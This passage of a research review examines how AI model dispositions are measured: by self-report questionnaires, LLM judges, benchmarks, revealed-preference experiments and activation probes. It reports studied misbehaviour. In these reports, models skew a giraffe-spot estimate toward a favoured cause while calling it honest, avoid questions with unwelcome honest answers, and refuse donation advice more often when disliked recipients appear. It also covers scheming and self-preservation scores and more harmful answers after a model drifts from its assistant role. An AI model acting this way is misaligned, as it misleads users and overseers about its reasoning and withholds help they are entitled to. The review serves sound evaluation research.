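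It is more useful for checking whether noise in the ratings could explain why self-reports failed. Noise doesn't explain the failure for guardedness, where the ceiling is 0.78 and the corrected correlation is −0.18.

The choice of reliability figure also matters. Contreras used consistency between runs, so a fixed answering habit, such as always agreeing, counts as perfect reliability. If Contreras had used the consistency between statements and scenarios instead, the reliability of the self-reports would have been around zero and the formula would have given no usable result.

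### Biases that judges share

Researchers use LLM judges because they can rate thousands of replies cheaply. The best-known biases of these judges are favouring answers in certain positions in a list, longer answers, and text from their own model family. To reduce these biases, researchers swap the order of answers, adjust for length, avoid having a judge rate models from its own family, and use several judges at once.

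Contreras's data show the length bias clearly. The model judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

Contreras's result on responsiveness may be evidence of a less visible bias. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings, so someone who checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have concluded that it worked. Contreras suggests that training gives models a shared picture of how a helpful assistant sounds, which could influence both their self-reports and their ratings of other models' replies. The correlation between self-reports and the judges' ratings rose to 0.67 after adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

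The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras ran the test on one factor without correcting for the other four. Some of the difference comes from noise in the human ratings, because people rated far fewer replies. Correcting for this raises the human figure to 0.26, about half the judges' 0.53. With only 25 models, he can't rule out that a single underlying quality explains all three sets of scores. He calls the pattern suggestive, which seems right.

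Checking whether judges agree can't detect a bias they all share. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of what the reply deserves, a bias common to all judges, and the judge's own random error, and that the three parts are uncorrelated, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5.

| | Correlation between two judges | Correlation between a judge and what the reply deserves |
|---|---|---|
| No shared bias | 0.67 | 0.82 |
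| Shared bias | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The shared bias makes the judges agree more but makes each of them less accurate. Averaging over more judges reduces only their random errors, so in this example even the average score from a thousand judges would correlate at no more than about 0.71 with the scores the replies deserve. Detecting the bias requires a rater who doesn't share it, in practice usually a person.

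The risk is smaller when a judge only has to match a reply to one of two actions, as in STAR. It also applies to the trait vectors that researchers build with the help of judges.

### One factor behind 37 behaviors

Contreras's requests are single, friendly questions, whereas *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) puts models in situations where good behavior has a downside. The benchmark, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, has 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attacks, acceptance of human oversight, and scheming. Many scenarios last several turns, and some include simulated tools.

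In one scenario, the tested model tells a user that the economics of their business don't work, and the user replies by mentioning their experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains the criticism and fails if it defers to the claimed authority. In many scenarios, a second model decides whether to apply further pressure, for example only if the tested model has begun to waver. This saves time, but it may exaggerate the differences between models, because those that waver also face a harder test.

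Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the judge, scoring each conversation from 1 to 5 against written criteria. Petrova and Burden checked its scores on 50 conversations, each of which five people also rated. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score, but the judge and the people rarely identified the same failures. On a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, they reached 0.69 for good behaviors and 0.11 for bad ones. A judge's agreement with people on overall scores is therefore not enough reason to trust it about which trait was at fault.

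Average scores for the 24 models ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on the others. A single component explained 60.2% of the variance across the 37 behaviors, and the next largest explained 7.8%. Petrova and Burden compare the largest component to the *g* factor in intelligence research, the general ability that links people's results on different mental tests.

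If they are right, "honesty" and "resistance to manipulation" are largely two names for the same difference between models. But several other things could produce one large component:

- *Capability.* Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what models can do, the component correlated with that score at 0.72. Capability therefore accounts for about half of it.
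- *Training effort.* Petrova and Burden note that developers may work on many of these behaviors at once. A company that invests heavily in safety would then raise all 37 scores without there being one underlying trait.
- *The judge.* One model scored everything. If it approves of a certain careful tone, models with that tone gain on every behavior.

Petrova and Burden found negligible favouritism by Claude towards Claude models. This answers only part of the last concern, because a judge can also give higher scores to a style that several companies' models share. Having people or an unrelated model score a large sample of transcripts, then repeating the analysis, would test for this directly. Plisiecki and colleagues also found one dominant component in questionnaire answers, and it would be useful to know whether the same models score high on both components.

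Self-preservation was the only behavior that didn't fit the pattern. Its correlation with the component was −0.11, which Petrova and Burden interpret as a possible tension between pursuing goals and accepting shutdown. With only 24 models, a correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero, so it isn't evidence of a tension.

The category scores still provide information that the overall ranking doesn't. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness, and robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models.

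### Conversations with real users

A fixed set of prompts covers only what its designers thought to test. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead used users' real conversations with Claude. The Anthropic team randomly sampled 700,000 from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended on more than facts.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read these conversations and named the values in each reply, meaning the considerations that seemed to guide it. If a user complains about being in the wrong role at work and Claude suggests reshaping the job, the label might be "personal agency". The labels weren't taken from a human inventory or any other fixed list. This produced 3,307 distinct values, which the team grouped by similarity into five families: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

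The values Claude expressed most often were "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%). Others depended heavily on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. When a user expressed a value such as authenticity, Claude often expressed it too, but it tended to respond to deception by appealing to honesty.

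Unlike a benchmark, field data show how often a behavior occurs. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of these conversations, so a test made up mostly of conflicts would poorly represent ordinary use. Three quarters of the values appeared in fewer than one conversation in 2,500, so a benchmark of 904 scenarios would probably miss most of them. Some rare, undesirable values led the team to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

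The drawback is that users choose the subject. If one model's users ask for relationship advice and another's ask for code, the models' replies will express different values even if their dispositions are identical. Researchers avoid this problem by giving every model the same prompts.

The labels also have a weakness, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned them and about 91% of the conversations were with that same model. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate in 98.8% of cases, but a reviewer can accept a flattering label such as "thorough" without asking whether a less flattering one, such as "long-winded", fits equally well. Asking people to label the same conversations without seeing Claude's labels would be a stricter check.

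In 2026 Anthropic published a successor that is closer to a measure of disposition. It reduces the thousands of values to a few dimensions based on which ones occur together. For example, replies that the labelling model marks as "warm" are often also marked as "encouraging" and "positive". According to the technology news site The Decoder, the study covers 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May 2026 and finds systematic differences between Claude models and between languages. It adjusts statistically for the task, the topic and the user's own values, which solves much of the problem that users choose the subject.

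After that adjustment, the four main dimensions capture only about 15% of the remaining variation. This is compatible with the 60.2% that Petrova and Burden found, because they compared averages over many scenarios, and averaging removes most of the variation between conversations. The low share suggests that knowing a model's general profile would help little in predicting the values it expresses in any single reply. The labels again came from a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, so a preference shared by Claude models could affect both the replies and the dimensions that describe them.

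## Choices that the model has to carry out

An observer can rate only what comes up in a conversation, and users normally decide what the model works on. Researchers can instead offer a model two tasks, have it do the one it picks, and infer its dispositions from many of these choices.

The idea comes from economics. Paul Samuelson's *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948) set out how economists could infer what people want from what they buy. If a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money, her purchase reveals a preference for apples. If she only tells an interviewer which fruit she would buy, that is a stated preference. She doesn't have to pay for the fruit or eat it, so she can name whichever sounds healthier. Describing the hypothetical purchase in more detail doesn't change this. Experimenters therefore carry out some of the participants'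 choices, often with real money, so that someone who misreports a preference may get the option they like less.

By this standard, most tests of models, including the police scenarios, record only stated preferences.

### Twenty models and three kinds of choice

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models choices that they then had to carry out. The models came from ten developers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team ran three experiments:

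- The model chose between a short list of items and one twice as long, such as 20 or 40 temperatures to convert. Three kinds of list were tedious (temperatures, Roman numerals, words to sort) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms).
- The model chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora, with 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The other 20 were "leisure" questions, which the team generated from what models write when they can write anything.
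- The model chose between two work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations.

In every prompt, the researchers told the model to write A or B on the first line and then start on the option it had chosen. They cut off the work tasks after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

The work tasks are the least convincing as real choices. The prompt says that someone will assign the model one of the tasks and would like to know its preference first, which sounds like a survey question. Some tasks also depend on reference files that the model never receives.

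### From choices to scores

Counting how often a model picks each option would be misleading, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely the model is to choose one over the other. Their version has an extra term for position. If option i comes first and option j second,

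P(i chosen) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S_i − S_j + b)/400))

S_i and S_j are the scores of the two options. The term b is the model's bias towards the first position, and it is negative if the model favours the second. Dividing by 400 puts the scores on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

When b is 0 and the gap is 600 points, the model picks the higher-scoring option about 97% of the time, from 1/(1 + 10^(−1.5)). A gap of 100 points gives 64%. If the gap is 100 and b is 200, the model picks the higher-scoring option 85% of the time when it comes first and 36% when it comes second, so a researcher who used only one order could conclude that the model prefers the lower-scoring option. Randomising the order, as Wang and colleagues did, lets researchers estimate b and keep it out of the scores.

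Some of the biases are very large. On the work tasks, b was 964 for Llama 3.3 70B. By the formula, that model would pick the first task 89% of the time even if the second one scored 600 points higher. A model's bias can also change direction with the kind of choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second of two questions (−284) but towards the first of two work tasks (+196).

### Tedious lists and "leisure" questions

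A model may choose shorter lists just because it avoids long outputs, so the team compared tedious and creative lists of equal output length. For each kind of list, they estimated how often the model chose the shorter version at each length, then averaged the result over the lengths the model typically produced. Tedium aversion is the average for tedious lists minus the average for creative ones. A model that chose the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious lists and 50% for creative ones would score 0.30.

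Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, and the gap was larger in models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that answered without reasoning, though the second is not statistically significant with so few models.

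"Tedium aversion" may be the wrong name for this pattern, because a model that avoids errors would produce the same gap as one that avoids boring work. The tedious lists have right and wrong answers, and the prompt forbids the model to show any working. Converting 160 temperatures gives it many more chances to make a mistake than converting 80, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A dull list that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as one to copy out, would help to tell these explanations apart.

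To make the leisure questions, the researchers first let the models write essays about anything. Llama 3.3 70B classed 336 of the 400 essays as "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The same model then read essays and, for each one, invented a casual Quora question that it might answer. For example, an essay on fungi led to a question about what makes fungi so special.

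Nearly every model ranked these questions highest, often by hundreds of points. Concept explanations and troubleshooting came next, and all 20 models gave strongly negative scores to questions asking for ethical judgements or recommendations of products and services. The agreement between free writing and forced choice is useful evidence because the two formats differ and free writing offers no options.

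The preference may still have little to do with leisure. A question about fungi resembles a request to explain a concept, which was the second most popular category, and it involves no user with a problem to solve. The team could test this by generating questions in the same way from human-written essays. If models choose those questions just as often, the preference is for broad, open subjects rather than the models' own favourite topics.

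Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences "emergent", meaning that the aims of training don't readily explain them. They acknowledge that without base models for comparison, they can't say at which stage of training the preferences appeared. A preference for contemplative essays could be a side effect of training an assistant to sound thoughtful.

### Avoiding unwelcome truths

A second analysis used features of 514 questions instead of their categories. The 20 models labelled each question on 15 features, such as how well written it was, how much harm an answer could do and how likely the asker was to find an honest answer unwelcome. A Bradley–Terry model then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered a question's score with the other features held constant.

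Questions with a high chance of an unwelcome answer scored an average of 310 points lower than those with a low chance. If two questions differ only in that chance, a model with no position bias would pick the one with the higher chance about 14% of the time. Only explicit obscenity had a larger effect (−463 points). Models also preferred questions to which they could give a very helpful answer (+204 points).

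Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy" and suggest that training may have taught models to avoid honest but unflattering answers. The data support avoidance but not sycophancy, since a model that answers a different question hasn't flattered anyone. In ordinary use, a person also asks just one question, and the model can't swap it for an easier one. Because the models answered the questions they chose, researchers could check whether models that often avoid awkward questions also give softer answers when they do choose one.

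A further weakness is that the main analysis explains each model's choices by its own labels. If something else makes a model avoid a question, it might also make the model label that question as awkward. The effects of the features changed noticeably when the team instead used the most common label among all 20 models. The two sets of results correlated at 0.64, with some of the largest differences for obscenity and unwelcome truths. Wang and colleagues think this strengthens their case, since a model avoids the questions that it labels as awkward itself. But a bias shared by the labels and the choices would produce the same result. Human labels would separate these two explanations. The general pattern of avoidance did remain when the team used the shared labels.

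### Capability and coherent choices

If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, its choices form a cycle, and no set of scores for the three options can reproduce all three choices. Wang and colleagues measure coherence by the share of option triplets that produce a cycle. Three pairwise choices have eight possible patterns, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce cycles 25% of the time.

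More capable models produced fewer cycles on the Quora questions. The correlation between the capability index and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, and the rank correlation was −0.65. Position bias explains part of this, because the researchers counted cycles in the raw choices. If the order of the options is random, a model that always picks the first one is choosing between the tasks at random, which produces cycles.

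The table shows how the link changes when the team removes the models with a position bias of 200 points or more.

| Choices | Models left | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 14 of 20 | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
| Work tasks | 13 of 20 | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

The remaining evidence is moderate for questions and almost nonexistent for work tasks. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because, they argue, incoherent choices are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the concern is whether someone could exploit a model's contradictory choices. But a tendency to pick the first option isn't a preference between tasks, so the filtered results are more relevant to whether capable models have more coherent preferences.

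The team also measured how far the fitted choice probabilities are from 50%, after removing position bias. This measure of strength rose with capability for questions (0.51) and for work tasks (0.55). It is better evidence than the cycle rate, but it still partly depends on position bias. When a model nearly always picks the first option, its choices contain little information about the tasks, and the fitting procedure pulls the scores towards zero. Asking about every pair in both orders, as TRAIT does with its answer options, would solve much of this problem.

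### Hypothetical dilemmas under the same name

Several studies use "revealed preference" for a choice that a model makes in a detailed story but doesn't have to carry out. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) first ask a model about a general principle and take the answer as its stated preference. They then describe specific cases in which the principle should apply, and call the model's choices in these cases its revealed preference. Their test set has 23 general questions, each with several cases, and covers risk, fairness, morality and other subjects.

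If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten rewordings of the general question but follows it in half of the cases, the deviation is |0.5 − 0.9|, or 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that small changes of context often reverse a model's preference.

Some of the comparisons can't support that conclusion. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching case, the model is told that it is Peter and must choose between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is better looking. A model can answer that most people put looks first and still choose Veronica as Peter without contradicting itself. In another pair, the general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and the model then has to complete a sentence about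 a nurse with "she" or "he". It can't choose a neutral option such as "they", so an unbiased model has no way to show that it is unbiased.

Two of the paper's published numbers also contradict each other. On one risk question, Gemini has a simple deviation of 0.312 but a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.000. This divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero only if they are identical.

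Mahajan and colleagues also use the term "revealed preferences" for choices in moral dilemmas. Agreement between these choices and the models' stated values rose or collapsed depending on where models could answer "equal" or "depends", largely because they gave such answers often. In abstract comparisons of values, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that answers neutrally on 90% of them states a preference on only 12, too few to rank all 16 values. In the dilemmas, some small Mistral models answered neutrally almost every time.

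Mistaking indifference for preference is a serious problem with any forced choice, including one that the model carries out. Wang and colleagues gave models no option for indifference between tasks. The Bradley–Terry scores can show indifference as a probability near 50%, but an indifferent model that habitually chooses technical-sounding options would appear to have a strong preference. Adding a third option, such as letting the researcher decide, would show how many of the preferences remain when the model isn't forced to choose.

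Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before it answered the dilemmas. This often lowered the agreement between the ranking and the model's choices, and consistently did so for the Claude models. A model's stated ranking is therefore a poor guide to its choices, even when the ranking is in its instructions.

### Whether preferences predict other behavior

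A preference is more useful as a measure of disposition if it predicts what a model does when nobody asks it to choose. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with five unnamed frontier models. They first measured stated preferences by having each model compare 72 potential donation recipients in pairs, which gave every recipient an Elo score. When the models ranked 36 of the recipients directly, the order was nearly the same, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

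In separate conversations, a simulated user asked for advice on where to donate. The advice closely matched the models' preferences (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). This match is less impressive than it looks because asking which recipient a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one to donate to, although the separate conversations do rule out priming. The refusals are more informative. All five models refused to give donation advice more often when the options included recipients they liked less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). A user who asked about only one charity would never notice this pattern.

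The link nearly disappeared on tasks other than giving advice about donations. In one test, the models answered reading questions after being told that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they liked the recipient, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no relationship. The largest difference was less than one percentage point, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Harder tasks that required tools showed no detectable effect, but these tests covered only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect.

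Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models write better when a preferred outcome depends on it, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Seven models first made hypothetical choices between outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another. Each model's stated preferences were highly consistent, since a set of scores for each model predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three LLM judges compared pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

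| What differed between the two prompts | Which entry the table counts | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal to try hard | Appeal to try hard | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from 50%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain from a preferred outcome. The other rows are evidence against the most obvious objections. The models could write better when told to, the judges could tell the difference, and an outcome in the prompt could affect the writing, since models wrote worse when success would fund something like a biological weapon.

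In the discussion of the LessWrong post on the study, *do llms have desires*, a reader objected that models can probably tell that the sponsor isn't real. The reply was that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same unlikely story and still had an effect, and that suspicion seldom appeared in the models' reasoning. This doesn't settle the matter, because a model may have learned to respond badly to any mention of biological weapons, real or not, while a sponsor's promise to save lives in return for a good essay would affect its work only if it took the promise seriously. The study also has no human comparison, and professional writers might not produce visibly better abstracts for a charity they like either.

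Preferences seem to have more influence when a task has several acceptable answers. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models favoured the activities they had said they preferred. The bias persisted when the models had a clock they could use to generate a random choice.

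Another of their tests has a user ask for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mention a bet. In one version, a good cause receives money if the estimate is above a threshold, and in another it receives money if the estimate is below it. Most models gave estimates that leaned towards the good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 started at about 54 million spots and revised the figure step by step to 36 million, just under a threshold of 40 million, while its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

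These results are compatible with those of Zhou and Ackerman. Nobody can check the giraffe estimate, and either leisure activity is a valid random pick, so a preference can change the answer without making it worse, whereas writing a deliberately weaker essay goes against what developers train for. But Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If that result holds up, preferences can affect effort too, at least when the action itself benefits the recipient.

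### Inferring a preference from decisions

Researchers can infer a model's preferences from a series of decisions instead of asking about them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with medical cases. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of an illness and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then estimated how strongly the model avoided false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals by looking for the weights that best explained its decisions.

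Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral, and the model assigns illness a probability of 20%. The expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so a model with these losses should defer. If it repeatedly diagnoses the illness in similar cases instead, the estimated loss for deferring has to go up.

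The team also asked the models what costs they would use, both in general and for particular patients. The table shows the percentage of decisions that each set of costs predicts correctly.

| Model | Stated in general | Stated for the case | Inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
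| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

For three of the four models, the stated costs describe the decisions poorly. The comparison favours the inferred costs, though, because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions that the table counts. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, where a rule that always predicts a model's most common decision would do well too. Comparing the inferred costs with that rule would show how much they add.

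A better test is whether the inferred costs predict what happens when the prompt changes. When the researchers told a model which costs to use, the predicted and actual improvements in its decisions had a correlation of 0.56. When they told it the true probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26, because the models also began to defer less. The inferred preference had changed along with the information, so it depended partly on the prompt. The decisions also had no consequences for any patient, so they were hypothetical in Samuelson's sense, despite the paper's title.

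*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check with games. It predicts the model's choices from preferences fitted to separate questions, then compares those predictions with the model's choices in the final round, when a player no longer has to think ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model earned for itself.

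### What the choice costs, and what to call it

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model states its choice by writing A or B before it does any of the work. The only difference from a survey is that the prompt has told it to continue with the chosen task. It would be easy to test whether this instruction matters by offering the same pairs with and without it, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison. It therefore doesn't show that these models' revealed preferences differ from their stated ones.

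It is also unclear how much of a burden the work is for a model. A person who chooses to sort 160 words loses time and gets bored, but a model has nothing else to do and won't remember the list in a new conversation. Wang and colleagues use the number of tokens as a stand-in for effort and acknowledge that it may be a poor one. They also say that the choices have "real consequences" for the models, which their data can't establish. A safer claim is that each choice determines what the model writes next, which is enough to study preferences if they are defined, as Wang and colleagues define them, as dispositions to choose.

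Researchers could learn more by making the model do tedious work to get the question it prefers. They could offer it a choice between an ordinary question and one about fungi that requires converting 20 temperatures first, then raise the number to 40 and 80 and record when it switches to the ordinary question. The number of conversions at which it switches would measure how strong the preference is. Wang and colleagues argue that a model's awareness of being tested matters less in their study than in most, because there is no obvious right answer to aim for. However, asking a model for a preference does encourage it to have one.

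An advantage of this method is that it needs no human questionnaire, with its list of traits and statements about the self, and no judge to decide whether a reply sounds agreeable. The tasks also do not have to resemble anything psychologists have studied in people, so the choices can reveal patterns that no inventory covers, such as a consistent dislike of real estate work. Other researchers look for preferences in a model's activations, which also avoids asking the model to describe itself.

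The choices give researchers a ranking of tasks, but many descriptions of a model fit the same ranking. "Tedium-averse" and "covertly sycophantic" are the researchers' interpretations, just as "agreeable" was the psychologists'. The rankings also vary little between models, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings of the question categories, so researchers can learn more from these rankings about what assistants have in common than about how they differ. To treat tedium aversion as a disposition that some models have more of, researchers would need to show that the models with the largest gap on lists also cut corners when a user assigns them a dull job.

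## Probes that read trait scores from activations

The methods so far measure a model's dispositions from what it writes. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also run it themselves and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They can turn these activations into a trait score without asking the model to describe itself. To do this, they first need examples with known scores, and the source of those scores largely determines what the measurement means.

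### From activations to a score

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of processing steps called layers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers. Each layer updates the list, partly with information from earlier tokens, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The activations at a given layer are the numbers in the list at that stage. Just as a list of two numbers can represent a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 5,376 numbers, as in Google's Gemma 3 27B, can represent a point in a space with 5,376 dimensions.

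A linear probe predicts a score from one such list with the formula

s = w · a + b + ε

The probe models a trait score as s = w · a + b + ε, where s is the score, a is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, b is a constant and ε is the error. To calculate w · a, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the w and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors on texts with known scores.

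In this invented example, the model has only two activations and the texts come from three characters.

| Character | First activation | Second activation | Known extraversion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |

The weights 1 and −0.5 with a constant of 2 fit all three. For character A, the probe gives 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 3.5. A new text with activations (2, 2) gets a score of 3.0.

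The weights also define a direction, (1, −0.5). Moving a point along this direction raises the score, while moving it at a right angle, along (1, 2), leaves the score unchanged. In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running and check whether the output changes.

The perfect fit in the table is not evidence that the probe works, because two weights and a constant can fit almost any three scores. Real probes have thousands of weights, so they can also fit their training examples very closely by chance. Testing a probe therefore requires examples it wasn't trained on.

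### A probe trained on 406 fictional characters

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for a direction for each Big Five trait in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 characters from films, books and television, and briefly explain every answer. They took each character's trait scores from the answers and used the explanations as a description of the character.

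The model then received these descriptions, an instruction to respond consistently with them, and ten ordinary requests. The requests ranged from describing a difficult decision, which left room for personality, to naming the three primary colors, which left very little. A smaller Llama model playing Soprano named the colors and added, "Now, can we focus on something that actually matters?"

The researchers recorded activations at every layer while the model read the prompt and while it replied. They averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait to even out the peculiarities of individual characters. They then fitted one direction for each trait at each layer. The averaging leaves few data points, because the mean of ten answers on a five-point scale can take only 41 values.

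To test the directions on new material, Frising and Balcells gave the model adjectives associated with the high or low end of a trait. The directions cleanly separated the two groups, most clearly in the middle to late layers. They plot this separation as curves but don't give an accuracy figure, and they don't test the probe on characters left out of training. The adjective test is evidence that the directions capture how the model represents the meanings of trait words, but it doesn't show whether the probe can predict behavior.

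The steering tests come closer to behavior. The researchers gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and had it pick the five that fitted it best. As they added more of the extraversion direction, its picks moved in steps from introverted statements to extraverted ones. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength.

Frising and Balcells found that steering had little effect on open-ended text. They judged this by reading the replies, without raters or a scoring method. They published replies to the request about a difficult decision at five steering strengths, and four of the five are stories about a work or career choice. They could have missed a subtle change in tone, but no change as clear as the forced-choice result appears.

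Picking statements that fit oneself is a form of self-report, and five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire that supplied the training scores. The study therefore shows that the direction can change how the model describes itself, but offers little evidence that it makes the model act more outgoing.

### Whose trait the probe measures

The training scores are Llama's judgements of the characters, so they can contain the same errors as any other questionnaire answers from a model. Based on the published answers, Tony Soprano scores 2.7 on agreeableness and Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, scores 1.6. Answering as Soprano, the model disagreed both that he feels little concern for others and that he sympathizes with their feelings. It answered "Disagree" to eight of the ten agreeableness items. Answering "Disagree" to all ten would give a score of 2.8, so Soprano's 2.7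 may reflect a habit of disagreeing more than his character.

Frising and Balcells checked that the scores fall within the range found in 300,000 human responses, but a score within that range can still be wrong for the character. The characters come from an online quiz that has its own baseline scores for them, and comparing the two sets of scores would be an easy check.

The probe may also respond to the character's identity. The descriptions contain no names, but when the researchers showed Tony Soprano's description to ChatGPT-5, it guessed him first, with a stated confidence of 95%. If the activations indicate that the speaker is a mob boss, a probe can predict low agreeableness even if the model doesn't represent agreeableness separately. Training the probe without characters from crime dramas and then testing it on them would show how much it relies on such clues.

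Even a perfect measure of a model's concept of agreeableness would not show how agreeable the assistant itself is. A model has to represent rudeness to help a user reply to a rude colleague, even if its advice is kind. To measure the assistant's disposition, researchers would have to take probe readings from the default assistant in ordinary conversations and check whether those readings predict its behavior, such as how often it gives up a correct answer under pressure.

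### Locating the default assistant among other characters

The role a model is playing is a simpler label than a trait score. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost. An LLM judge read every reply, and the researchers dropped those that didn't take on the role. They then averaged the activations over each role's remaining replies, and over replies without a role.

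Roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like evaluator and reviewer. This direction was nearly the same in all three models, and the default assistant was close to the evaluator end. The researchers therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the default assistant's average activations minus the average over all fully played roles. A reply's position on this axis indicates how closely the model's current state resembles its usual one.

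This measure predicts held-out behavior. In 2,750 conversations, the model first answered a harmless question in a role. Each conversation then continued separately with each of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model then gave a harmful answer. The correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers.

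Some of this prediction may not require activations. The role prompt was still in the conversation when the harmful request arrived, and anyone who read it would expect more harmful answers from a demon than from an angel. Lu and colleagues found that these two roles were a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its default, but not which traits it has taken on. Comparing the axis's predictions with those of a judge who reads only the first reply would show what the activations add.

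A model's position on the axis also depends heavily on the user. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away when users worked through emotional problems or pressed them about AI self-awareness. A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. A single reading therefore measures the model's current mode more than its disposition. To measure a disposition, researchers would have to average readings over a fixed set of conversations.

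Comparing models would still be difficult, because each model has its own activations and axis. A reading of 10 in one model and 12 in another doesn't mean the second is more like an assistant. The same holds for trait probes. If two models each supply the scores used to train their own probes, a 4 for extraversion can mean something different in each.

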